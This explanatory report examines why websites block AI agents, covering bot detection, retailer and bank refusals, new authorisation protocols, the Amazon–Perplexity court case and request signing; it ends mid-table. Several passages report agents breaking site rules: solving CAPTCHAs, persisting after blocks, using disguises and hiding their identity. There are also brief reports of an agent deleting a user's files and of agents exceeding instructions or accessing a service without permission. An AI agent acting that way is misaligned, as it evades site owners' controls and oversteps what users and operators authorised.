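An agent can lose access by identifying itself honestly, following a site's instructions or declining to solve a test. The evidence is best for the first of these. *Detecting Bot Detection* found that 590 of 10,000 sites (about 6%) refused Chromium only when its headers showed that it was running without a window. That crawl used a measurement tool, and the headers didn't indicate its purpose, but the same filters could block an agent that identifies itself as automated.

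Respecting robots.txt has a similar effect. If a site adds a broad rule to the file because of aggressive crawlers, a shopping agent that follows robots.txt will stay away, but the crawlers may ignore the rule.

The disadvantage of declining CAPTCHAs depends on how often other agents pass them. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 errands run into a CAPTCHA and nothing else goes wrong. An agent that attempts the tests and passes half of them completes 90 errands, while one that declines and gives up completes 80. If the second agent instead asks its user to take the tests, and the user is available and successful in 15 of the 20 cases, it completes 95. Declining doesn't reduce the agent's access in this case, although it takes some of the user's time. The advantage disappears for someone who leaves an agent running overnight, or who uses an agent because the tests are inaccessible to them.

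Breaking the rules also doesn't reliably bring better access. GLM-5 gained nothing by persisting on Zillow, and Fayolle and colleagues found that disguises often made agents easier to spot. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1-Sol found far more legitimate alternatives than MiniMax-3.1-Flash and broke the rules much less often. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash explicit rules and a checklist for its final report, its success on blocked tasks rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and its rule-breaking fell from 11.0% to 8.3%.

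Those results can't show how much obeying rules lowers an agent's success rate, because Liu and colleagues counted a task as failed if the agent broke a rule, even if it returned the right answer. An agent that solved a CAPTCHA and found the requested page would therefore look less successful in their study than to its user. Zhang and colleagues judged mainly by the outcome, so the same agent could receive full credit. A company that wants to rank high when agents are judged by outcome has a reason to make its agent more persistent. Akkil and colleagues avoid creating this incentive by allowing human help, and they call it "ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs alone.

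The available evidence suggests that websites penalize software that openly declares itself automated, but it doesn't reliably show how large the penalty is for AI agents. Measuring that would require running the same agent on the same errands and comparing how many it completes when it follows its rules and when it ignores them, which none of these studies did.

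## Why do some websites refuse agents on purpose?

An agent that identifies itself and follows every rule still can't use a site whose owner has decided not to serve agents. Several large companies announced or confirmed such decisions in autumn 2026, soon after technology companies began offering agents to consumers. Meta launched Muse in early September, and rival agents included OpenAI's dots and one from a company called Instinct.

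### Amazon and Muse

Less than two weeks after the launch, Amazon stopped Muse from shopping on Amazon.com. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from the assistant entirely. Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. It also told Meta that Muse's "continued access" violated its policies, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Users reported that Instinct's agent, OpenAI's dots and xAI's Grok couldn't use Amazon either. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

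Amazon took this position well before Muse existed. In November 2025, during a dispute with the AI company Perplexity that later went to court, it said that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), which included the statement, noted that Amazon was building its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy For Me, buys products from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app.

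Some of those other companies have complaints similar to Amazon's. Retailers told The Information, a technology news site, that they thought Amazon was using bots to copy their product listings, and that the copies were sometimes out of date. Amazon answered that any retailer could opt out and that the feature was an experiment to help sellers find new customers. An opt-out lets retailers refuse, but only after they have noticed the agent.

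### Banks and brokers

On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank's written statement, reported by Hong (2026) in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, describes a narrower rule. JPMorgan refuses outside agents it detects trying to log in to an account with the customer's own details, but it still supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through an "open banking" provider, a company that passes account data from banks to other services.

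The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks agents that try to log in for its clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, objects to clients giving a chatbot their password because neither the client nor Schwab can then fully control what the outside system does. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi as restricting outside agents too.

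Wurster said that Schwab was blocking dozens of attempts a week, but not yet hundreds, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). He took the small number as a sign that people weren't ready to trust AI with their finances. The number may also be small because Schwab misses some agents, which are hard to notice when they run in a client's usual browser.

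### Yelp, Delta and the unexplained blocks

The review site Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents whose operators pay for its data licensing program, so its objection is to unpaid use.

Delta's position is less clear. The Verge reported that the airline "is preventing" agents from booking tickets for users, which could mean that Delta detects and blocks agents, or that it hasn't built a way for them to book. The agent can't book the ticket in either case, but only the first is a refusal like the one Amazon announced.

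The Verge also noted that some users said their agents could no longer open Cars.com and Amtrak. It suggested that more companies might be quietly blocking agents. However, a site can also start blocking agents because its security provider updated a detector. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, notes that some agents trigger systems meant to stop scrapers and fraudsters. The Information reported the same problem with the browser agents that OpenAI and Google released in 2025, which many sites treated as bots.

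Even a shop that wants business from agents can block them by accident. Its sales department may sign an agreement with Meta, but its bot detector will keep blocking Muse until someone adds an exception.

### Publishers that refuse by default

News publishers began blocking AI companies' crawlers well before shops and banks began refusing agents. *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one crawler that collects training data by January 2026. A site that blocks such a crawler may still admit agents.

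The more important change for agents is the move from blocklists, which refuse only the programs they name, to allowlists, which refuse every program they don't name. When the magazine publisher People Inc. switched to an allowlist, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Search Engine Journal. These figures count names from the User-Agent header, and one program can use several, so People Inc. may have blocked far fewer than 28,000 additional programs.

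An allowlist blocks every new agent until the publisher has heard of it and approved it, whereas a blocklist blocks only the agents the publisher has already objected to. A large company can ask for approval, but someone who has set up an open-source agent at home has little chance of getting it. A local agent whose header looks like ordinary Chrome would probably get in anyway, so an allowlist based on headers mainly keeps out agents that identify themselves.

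Reuters and Time have also adopted allowlists, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Alphonse Hardel, who runs content licensing at Reuters, acknowledged that robots.txt isn't binding. He described the message to AI companies as "if you want this, let's have a conversation". So Reuters blocks bots partly to start licensing negotiations.

A person using an agent to read one article isn't a party to those negotiations, but the block can stop them too. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, the writer complains of sometimes being unable to use AI tools to work with individual articles because publishers have blocked every kind of access by such tools.

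Publishers justify their blocks partly by comparing how many pages an AI company's crawlers take with how many readers its products send back. If a crawler copies 10,000 articles and the company's chatbot then sends the publisher ten visitors, the publisher has paid to serve 1,000 pages for each visitor it received.

The same ratio is misleading for agents. If a shopper's agent opens 15 pages and buys a pair of shoes, the shop has served 15 pages and received no visitors, but it has made a sale. An agent that summarises a news article for one reader is an intermediate case, because the publisher has reached a reader who hasn't seen the page or its ads.

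### Passwords, mistakes and disputed orders

Banks have a strong objection to agents using customers' passwords. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, including changing the address on the account or emptying the account. The customer may have asked only for last month's spending, but a password can't be limited to one task. The bank also can't easily tell an agent the customer trusts from a thief's program that has the same password.

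Operators have added their own safeguards. Muse lets users limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives didn't want it to ask about every small step, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Axios also writes that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

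A bank can't see any of these safeguards. When a transfer request arrives, the bank doesn't know whether the customer approved it, approved it without reading, or never saw it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general problem as intermediaries hiding the user from the server. According to Rijo's article on Cloudflare's position paper, the paper lists 14 problems with agents and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them.

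Shops have a similar problem with disputed orders. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a medium blue jacket and receives a large one. The customer blames the agent, the agent's operator blames the shop's confusing page, and the shop has to decide whether to pay for the return. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that such errors happen. If the customer denies ordering the jacket, the shop also has to work out whether a thief placed the order, and it has less evidence when the order came from a data centre than when it came from the customer's own phone.

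There is less evidence that customers' own agents have caused serious losses at banks. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Hong connects the banks' fears to other incidents, including one in which an agent accessed a public Medicare statistics service without permission. Hong also cites a research note on a crime campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them.

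Those criminals did not ask for permission, and a rule against Muse would not have stopped them. The rule helps indirectly, because a bank that turns away every agent using a password doesn't have to decide which ones are legitimate. A bank also can't wait for many losses before acting, since a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

### Server load

Agents can also make far more requests than the people they work for. Axios reports that companies are preparing for large numbers of agents that keep trying to get scarce tickets, services or goods, and it mentions the restaurant-booking service Resy.

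Suppose 2,000 people want a table at the same restaurant on Friday, and each checks the booking site for cancellations five times a day. The site receives 10,000 requests a day. If each person has an agent that checks once a minute, the site receives 2,880,000, which is 288 times as many. The restaurant still has the same number of tables, so the site pays for the extra traffic without selling anything more, and anyone who checks by hand has almost no chance of finding a cancellation first.

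This is a good reason to limit how often agents can check, or to offer a waiting list so they don't need to. It is a weaker reason to refuse them altogether, because an agent that makes one request and then books a table costs no more to serve than a person.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* reports that AI crawlers have stretched some sites' bandwidth to the limit. A small site that has been through this may block all automation, including agents that would have opened only a few pages.

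### Advertising and the customer relationship

Many websites earn money from ads and products that people see while looking for something else. A shopper looking for batteries on a large marketplace sees listings that sellers paid to promote and may add another item to the basket, while an agent can go straight to the batteries. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* presents the threat to advertising revenue as a reason for Amazon to keep outside agents away. It reports that Amazon used its robots.txt file to turn away two OpenAI programs, one of which fetches live pages to answer users' questions. By default, Cloudflare blocks agents from pages with ads on newly joined domains, which protects the same kind of income.

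Companies also fear losing direct contact with their customers. Neely, a consultant, describes a business that has spent 20 years building a direct relationship with its customers and now finds an intermediary answering their questions, keeping the data and taking part of the profit. In another article, *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) adds that a business can lose money even if no one charges it a fee. An agent can compare many sellers in seconds, so brands and loyalty matter less. The agent's operator also learns about demand across many businesses, which no single business can do.

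Some of these losses are gains for the customer, such as getting the cheapest suitable batteries without seeing any ads. The shop has a legitimate interest in its income, but unlike the concern about passwords, this reason for refusing agents applies even when the agent works perfectly.

In public, companies mostly cite security as their reason for refusing agents, but several also have a commercial reason. Amazon has its own shopping agents, and Schwab introduced an assistant called Charley in September. Their security concerns may still be valid. A useful test is whether a company will admit outside agents once those agents stop using passwords and accept limits on what they can do.

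### Whether the customer comes back

Neely reports that Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a company that blocks a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Whether that is true depends on how many blocked customers come back and do the task themselves.

A simple model shows when refusing agents makes commercial sense. Suppose that a shop makes a profit of m dollars on a sale, and that errors and disputes cost it c dollars on average when an agent is the buyer. A customer who visits in person brings in e extra dollars from ads and additional purchases. If the shop blocks the agent, the customer comes in person with probability p and otherwise buys elsewhere. Admitting the agent earns m − c, and blocking it earns p(m + e) on average. Blocking therefore pays when:

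p > (m − c) / (m + e)

The table applies this to two invented shops.

| | Small clothes shop | Large marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the sale (m) | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Extra income from a personal visit (e) | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Average cost of agents' errors (c) | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Share of customers who must return for blocking to pay | over 79% | over 42% |

The marketplace needs fewer of its customers to return, and more of them probably will, since they already have accounts there and may have paid for faster delivery. The clothes shop's customers can easily go to another shop. This may help explain why Amazon refuses agents while many smaller sellers welcome them. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has opened its storefronts to agents.

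Factors other than size also affect whether a retailer admits agents. Walmart is very large too, but it has agreed to let Muse shop on its site, as have Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. Amazon's competitors have an additional reason to admit agents, because they may win the customers whose agents Amazon turns away.

A bank has even less reason than Amazon to worry that refusing an agent will lose it a customer. Changing banks takes much more effort than trying another shop, so someone whose agent can't make a transfer will usually log in and make it themselves. The bank also earns little from the transfer. If one agent transfer in 10,000 went wrong and the bank refunded $2,000, refunds would average 20 cents per transfer, which might be more than the bank earned.

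Customers will probably become less likely to return as more people use agents and more competitors admit agents. A company's decision to refuse agents can therefore be sound today but a mistake within two years. Neely suggests that the refusals may be a bargaining position, which sites would drop for the right fee, or the start of a lasting split between sites that accept agents and sites that don't.

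*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared traffic changes at publishers that used robots.txt to block AI companies' bots with those at publishers that did not. Large publishers that blocked the bots ended up with less traffic than they would otherwise have had. This supports Meta's argument to some extent, but the study concerns bots that gather material for AI products. The effect on a bank or shop that blocks a customer's agent might be larger or smaller.

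### Paying for access

Several companies that refuse agents also offer them authorized access. The simplest case is Yelp's data licence, which lets an operator's agents use the data for a fee. Such a contract suits a company like Meta, but a person who runs an agent at home can't negotiate one with every site they visit.

Small websites have trouble selling licences too. Travel Lemming, a travel site whose owner urges others to block AI bots, says small and medium sites have mostly been left out of licensing deals so far. It says Cloudflare, TollBit, Fastly and Really Simple Licensing are developing systems that would let sites of any size take part.

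Websites could charge programs a small amount for each page they request. At a tenth of a cent per page, an errand that took 50 pages would cost five cents, while a crawler that copied 10 million pages would owe $10,000. The price would discourage bulk copying much more than ordinary errands. But it would also give an agent's operator a reason to send the agent to cheaper sites, and a user who asked for the best hotel might not know that the agent had skipped sites that charged more.

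Payment can replace lost advertising income or cover the cost of servers, but it doesn't address a bank's concern that an agent might empty an account.

### Access without the password

Banks prefer to limit what an agent can do. Muse users can connect their accounts through Plaid, a financial data company, to share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details. The agent can then answer a question about last month's spending but can't move money. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks tightened their restrictions.

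Schwab is testing its own connection for AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), traders in the first phase can connect one model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking AI programs to outside tools and data. Schwab controls the login, and the model can't move clients' funds. InternetUA reports that connected models will be able to look up balances and help with research.

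Scalable Capital, a German bank, went further in August. It lets customers use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse their portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades. To limit the risk, it requires the customer to approve each trade and doesn't let the assistants make payments or withdraw money.

AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* describes two of the standards developed for purchases through agents. The Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and Shopify, gives agents a common way to find out what a shop's systems support, read its current catalogue and apply a customer's loyalty benefits. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a person complete a purchase inside a ChatGPT conversation. With either protocol, an agent doesn't have to click through pages designed for people.

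### The Personal Agent Protocol

A newer standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, also covers other tasks, such as returning a jacket or changing a flight. Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service software, announced it on 6 October 2026. Neely lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other companies helping to develop it.

The Personal Agent Protocol website presents the standard as a middle option for companies, between blocking an agent and letting it log in with all of the customer's powers. In its hotel example, any agent may search for rooms. An agent can see a customer's reservations only after the customer signs in, and it can book a room only with the customer's approval.

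The process works as follows:

1. The company publishes a file called poppy.json at a standard address on its website. The file gives the company's name, how to sign in, and any interfaces it offers to agents.
2. The agent reads the file and checks that the sign-in service lists the company's domain as one it serves.
3. The customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both.
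4. The company gives the agent a temporary digital pass for the session. The agent keeps its permission until the customer or the company withdraws it.

The agent can then use the company's data interfaces, talk to the company's own AI agent, or browse the website. When it browses, the company can recognise the session and apply the customer's choices to each page.

This answers much of the objection to passwords, because the customer doesn't have to reveal one. The protocol still lets a company accept a customer's email and password from the agent, so the older practice can continue. It also lets each company decide which agents to admit, so Amazon could publish a poppy.json file and still refuse Muse.

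The standard went through four drafts in its first month, according to *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026), and reached version 1.0 in November. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, relays Sierra's announcement that every Shopify shop now publishes the file automatically and that Muse looks for it first on every site it visits. More than 100 companies had signed up as design partners.

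According to the post, the files of three Shopify shops and the company Mercury all still used version 0.4 on 17 November. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible, so an agent built only for the new version couldn't use any of them. The problem is probably temporary, but it means the number of shops with a file overstates how many an agent could deal with at that time.

Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are among the features that would matter most to banks and shops, but they are still future work. A shop could use them to show that a customer had agreed to a particular order at a particular price. For now, it knows only that the customer once let the agent make changes, which doesn't settle a dispute over an order for the wrong jacket.

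Neely thinks an open standard is better than a dozen private ones but worries about who will profit from it. Most customers will accept the recommended permissions, so whoever chooses the defaults will have a lot of influence. The announcement also left open who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Neely advises companies to ask whether an uncertified agent could still reach them. The answer matters as much to people who run their own agents, because a site that comes to rely on approved agents may have less reason to admit others.

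## Can the law keep an agent out, or make a website admit it?

A website that can't block an agent by technical means can ask a court to stop the agent's maker. Amazon did this with Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. The case led to the first decision by a US federal appeals court on how computer-crime law applies to AI agents.

### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads pages like any other browser. It also has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

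Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent header that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop had failed. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked.

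On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using Comet's agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Chesney called the question close. She held that customers' permission was not enough once Amazon had refused permission itself.

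The injunction never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, paused it on 17 March. On 4 August a three-judge panel lifted the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney's court. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's decision. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

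### Who "accesses" a website

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, lists what Amazon had to show about Perplexity:

- It intentionally accessed a computer.
- It had no authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
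- It obtained information from a protected computer by doing so.
- It caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

The panel decided the appeal on access alone. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" as a person, which in law includes a company. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes. So either the user or Perplexity had to be the one accessing the computer.

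The judges next looked at which computers exchange data. Only the browser on the user's machine requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with that machine but never contact Amazon's servers.

The Ninth Circuit panel also considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its instrument. It relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case that described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. In that case, a police sergeant had looked up a license plate for money in a database he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose, and the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA. The panel concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity.

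The panel was also concerned that if Perplexity had committed a crime, prosecutors might charge its customers with conspiracy or with aiding it. Courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favor, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts on one page. With its users' consent, it used their Facebook data to send promotional messages, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as the users. Chesney applied the same rule to Perplexity.

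The August panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It observed that the 2016 judges had mostly discussed whether Power had permission and had assumed that it accessed Facebook's computers. Wu concludes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the 2016 rule now applies only after a website proves that the agent's operator is the one accessing the site.

Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. The panel held that the user caused the access, even though that law defines access more broadly and includes causing input to a computer. Amazon could plausibly say that Perplexity's servers cause the input, because they choose which button the Assistant presses.

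### The arguments on each side

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside protected areas such as the checkout. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

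Both comparisons are partly right. A customer who asks for batteries decides to order them, but Perplexity's model may choose the search terms, the seller and the pack size. Safari makes none of these choices. The panel's test, based on whose computer contacts the site, is easy to apply but does little to show who made these decisions.

Amazon also compared Comet's visits to trespass, arguing that courts had forbidden similar intrusions for as long as trespass laws had existed, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to uphold 'narrow injunction' against Perplexity* (2026). The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

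The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. The judges said this brief gave the clearest description of how Comet works. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) stresses that a customer's Amazon password stays on the customer's device. It also argues that most Amazon pages are public, so nobody needs authorization to read them, as the Ninth Circuit had concluded about public LinkedIn profiles in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). But this argument doesn't cover customer accounts or the checkout, which the injunction concerned, and the panel did not need it.

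EFF and its partners also warned that if websites could veto the software their visitors use, a site could forbid password managers and screen readers. They cited the Friendly Social Browser, which changes how Facebook looks to the user. In 2020 Facebook threatened the browser's developers with liability under anti-hacking laws. They added that companies have used the CFAA against price-comparison tools for decades, and that journalists and researchers who study discrimination rely on automated browsing. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar point about journalism in a separate brief.

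The panel gave some weight to customers' interests, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

### What Amazon can still do

The ruling does not require Amazon to serve Comet's users. Amazon can still block agents by technical means, as it did with Muse the following month. According to a footnote in the opinion, it can also still regulate access through its terms of service.

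Terms of service can give a website a strong legal claim. Although hiQ won its appeal under the CFAA, the trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

Amazon's terms also bind its customers. Techdirt points out that if the user is the one accessing the site, a company that wants to stop agents can pursue that user, and a threatening letter may be enough without a lawsuit. Techdirt thinks fear of a public backlash may be all that holds Amazon back. Amazon can also close the accounts of customers who break its rules on agents, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

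In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says the difficulty with relying on contracts is that people might have to check the terms of every site they visit to avoid breaking them by accident. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and websites do need legal backing against hostile visitors.

The lawsuit continues. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had shown the required loss, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, such as trespass law. The judges also left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry.

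### Hosted agents

The panel's reasoning depends on the browser being on the user's machine. A hosted agent contacts the website from the operator's computers, so a court could more easily find that the operator accesses it. The website's owner would still have to prove the rest of its claim, including that the access was unauthorized. The table shows how the existing decisions would probably apply under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit.

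| | Public pages | Pages behind a login |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent | Little risk for the operator | Little risk for an operator whose agent works like Comet's |
| Hosted agent | Little risk, because of *hiQ* | Undecided, but *Power Ventures* favors a website that has told the operator to stop |

Wilson Sonsini advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. That advice favors agents that run on the user's computer over those that run on the operator's, even though the user's request may be the same. It is also inconvenient for users who want an agent to keep working while their computer is off.

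*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case that Goldman recalls, shows that the line between a tool and a service is hard to draw. Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software bought scarce tickets. As Goldman reads the case, ticket brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. An agent that runs locally but sends its traffic through its operator's addresses might raise the same problem.

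Wu proposes a test based on whose purposes the agent was serving, whether it is local or hosted. An operator would normally have the same right to enter a website as its user, but would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes. For example, an agent could open a customer's order history to reorder coffee, but its operator could not copy the history to build its own product. The test's weakness is that a website receives the agent's requests but not the user's instructions, so its owner might have to sue to find out which purpose a visit served. No court has adopted the proposal.

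Someone who rents a cloud server and runs an open-source agent on it is both user and operator. A website would find it harder to argue that an outsider had entered, since the account holder controls the machine. The August ruling doesn't address this arrangement either.

### Disability law

A legal duty to admit agents would have to come from other laws. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies when disabled customers need them, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court applied this rule and required the tour to let a golfer with a circulatory disorder ride in a cart.

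A person whose disability prevents them from using a website without an agent could ask for an exception to a ban on agents under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The site's owner might answer that the site already works with a screen reader, so the agent isn't necessary, or that letting software into accounts is unsafe. Courts disagree on whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a restaurant chain's website and app because they connected customers to physical restaurants. The Act does not mention AI agents, and it is unsettled whether a site must admit one as an aid.

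Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required online shops and consumer banking services to make their websites accessible, which includes working with assistive technology. The Act does not specify whether an AI agent counts as assistive technology, or whether a shop may block an agent that a disabled customer depends on.

### Access to bank data

Banking law comes closer to a duty to admit outside software. Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers their account information in electronic form. The Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for a person, but Congress wrote this long before AI agents, and banks dispute how far it extends to commercial data services. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules in 2024, but in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau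 from enforcing them while the bureau reconsidered them. Section 1033 covers information, so it gives an agent no right to move money.

The European Union's 2015 payment services directive, PSD2, requires banks to let authorised companies read payment accounts and start payments if the customer consents. A bank can refuse if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. An AI company could use this right if it obtained authorisation or worked through an authorised company, but someone running an agent at home could not. Banks may also direct these companies to a separate data connection, so PSD2 doesn't give agents a general right to click through a bank's website.

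### EU competition and platform law

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, requires Amazon to give its marketplace customers free, continuous access to the data they generate there, and to give the same access to any third party a customer authorises. An agent's operator could use this to obtain a customer's order history. However, this data-access duty does not expressly give an agent the right to search the shop or place an order.

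General competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to open its platform. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, Google's system for cars. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies' apps to use, refusing an app access can be unlawful even if the app could survive without the platform. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority, which was still investigating Meta, ordered the company to suspend terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp.

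Those cases concerned products that other companies offer on a platform. A shopping agent instead visits a website on a customer's behalf, and a marketplace could argue that it built its pages for people. The agent's operator would also have to prove that the marketplace was dominant, which most online shops are not. Neither decision settles whether a dominant marketplace must let a customer's agent in.

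## Does it help if agents sign their requests?

Few laws require websites to admit agents, so agent operators mostly depend on sites choosing to let them in. A site may be willing to serve honest agents but unable to tell them from scrapers and impostors. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing automated web requests, lets a site check which service sent a request.

### The case for special treatment

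In July 2025, Google's reCAPTCHA team told the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, that agents would need "special treatment" to succeed because security systems treat them as "guilty by association". The team argued that nearly everyone wants this, since users want to hand over tasks, operators want their agents to work, and sites want customers. It admitted that companies that fight abuse were "in the way right now".

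That is truer of a small clothes shop than of Amazon. But a site that does want agents' business needs some way to recognise the good ones.

Existing ways to identify an agent are poor. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, points out that User-Agent headers are easy to fake and that other customers may use the same cloud addresses. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation. The operator could also agree on a password with each site, but this is unworkable for an agent that might visit any site.

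### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical connection. The private key produces signatures. The public key can check them but can't produce them, so the operator can safely show it to everyone. The process has five steps:

1. The operator creates the two keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on its own website.
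3. Before each request, the agent's software writes out the parts it will sign, such as the website's domain, along with the time and an expiry time. It combines this text with the private key to calculate the signature.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address where the site can find the public key.
5. The site fetches the public key, unless it has a saved copy. It then writes out the same text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the expiry time.

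If someone alters a signed part of the request on the way, the site's text will differ from the text the agent signed, and the check will fail. A signature made for one shop also fails at another, because the signed text includes the domain. A security company such as Cloudflare usually does the checking for the site.

The software developer Simon Willison found these headers in August 2025 when he inspected a request from ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's hosted agent. Its User-Agent header named Chrome, so a site that read only that header would not have recognised the agent. The table explains the signed request.

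| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
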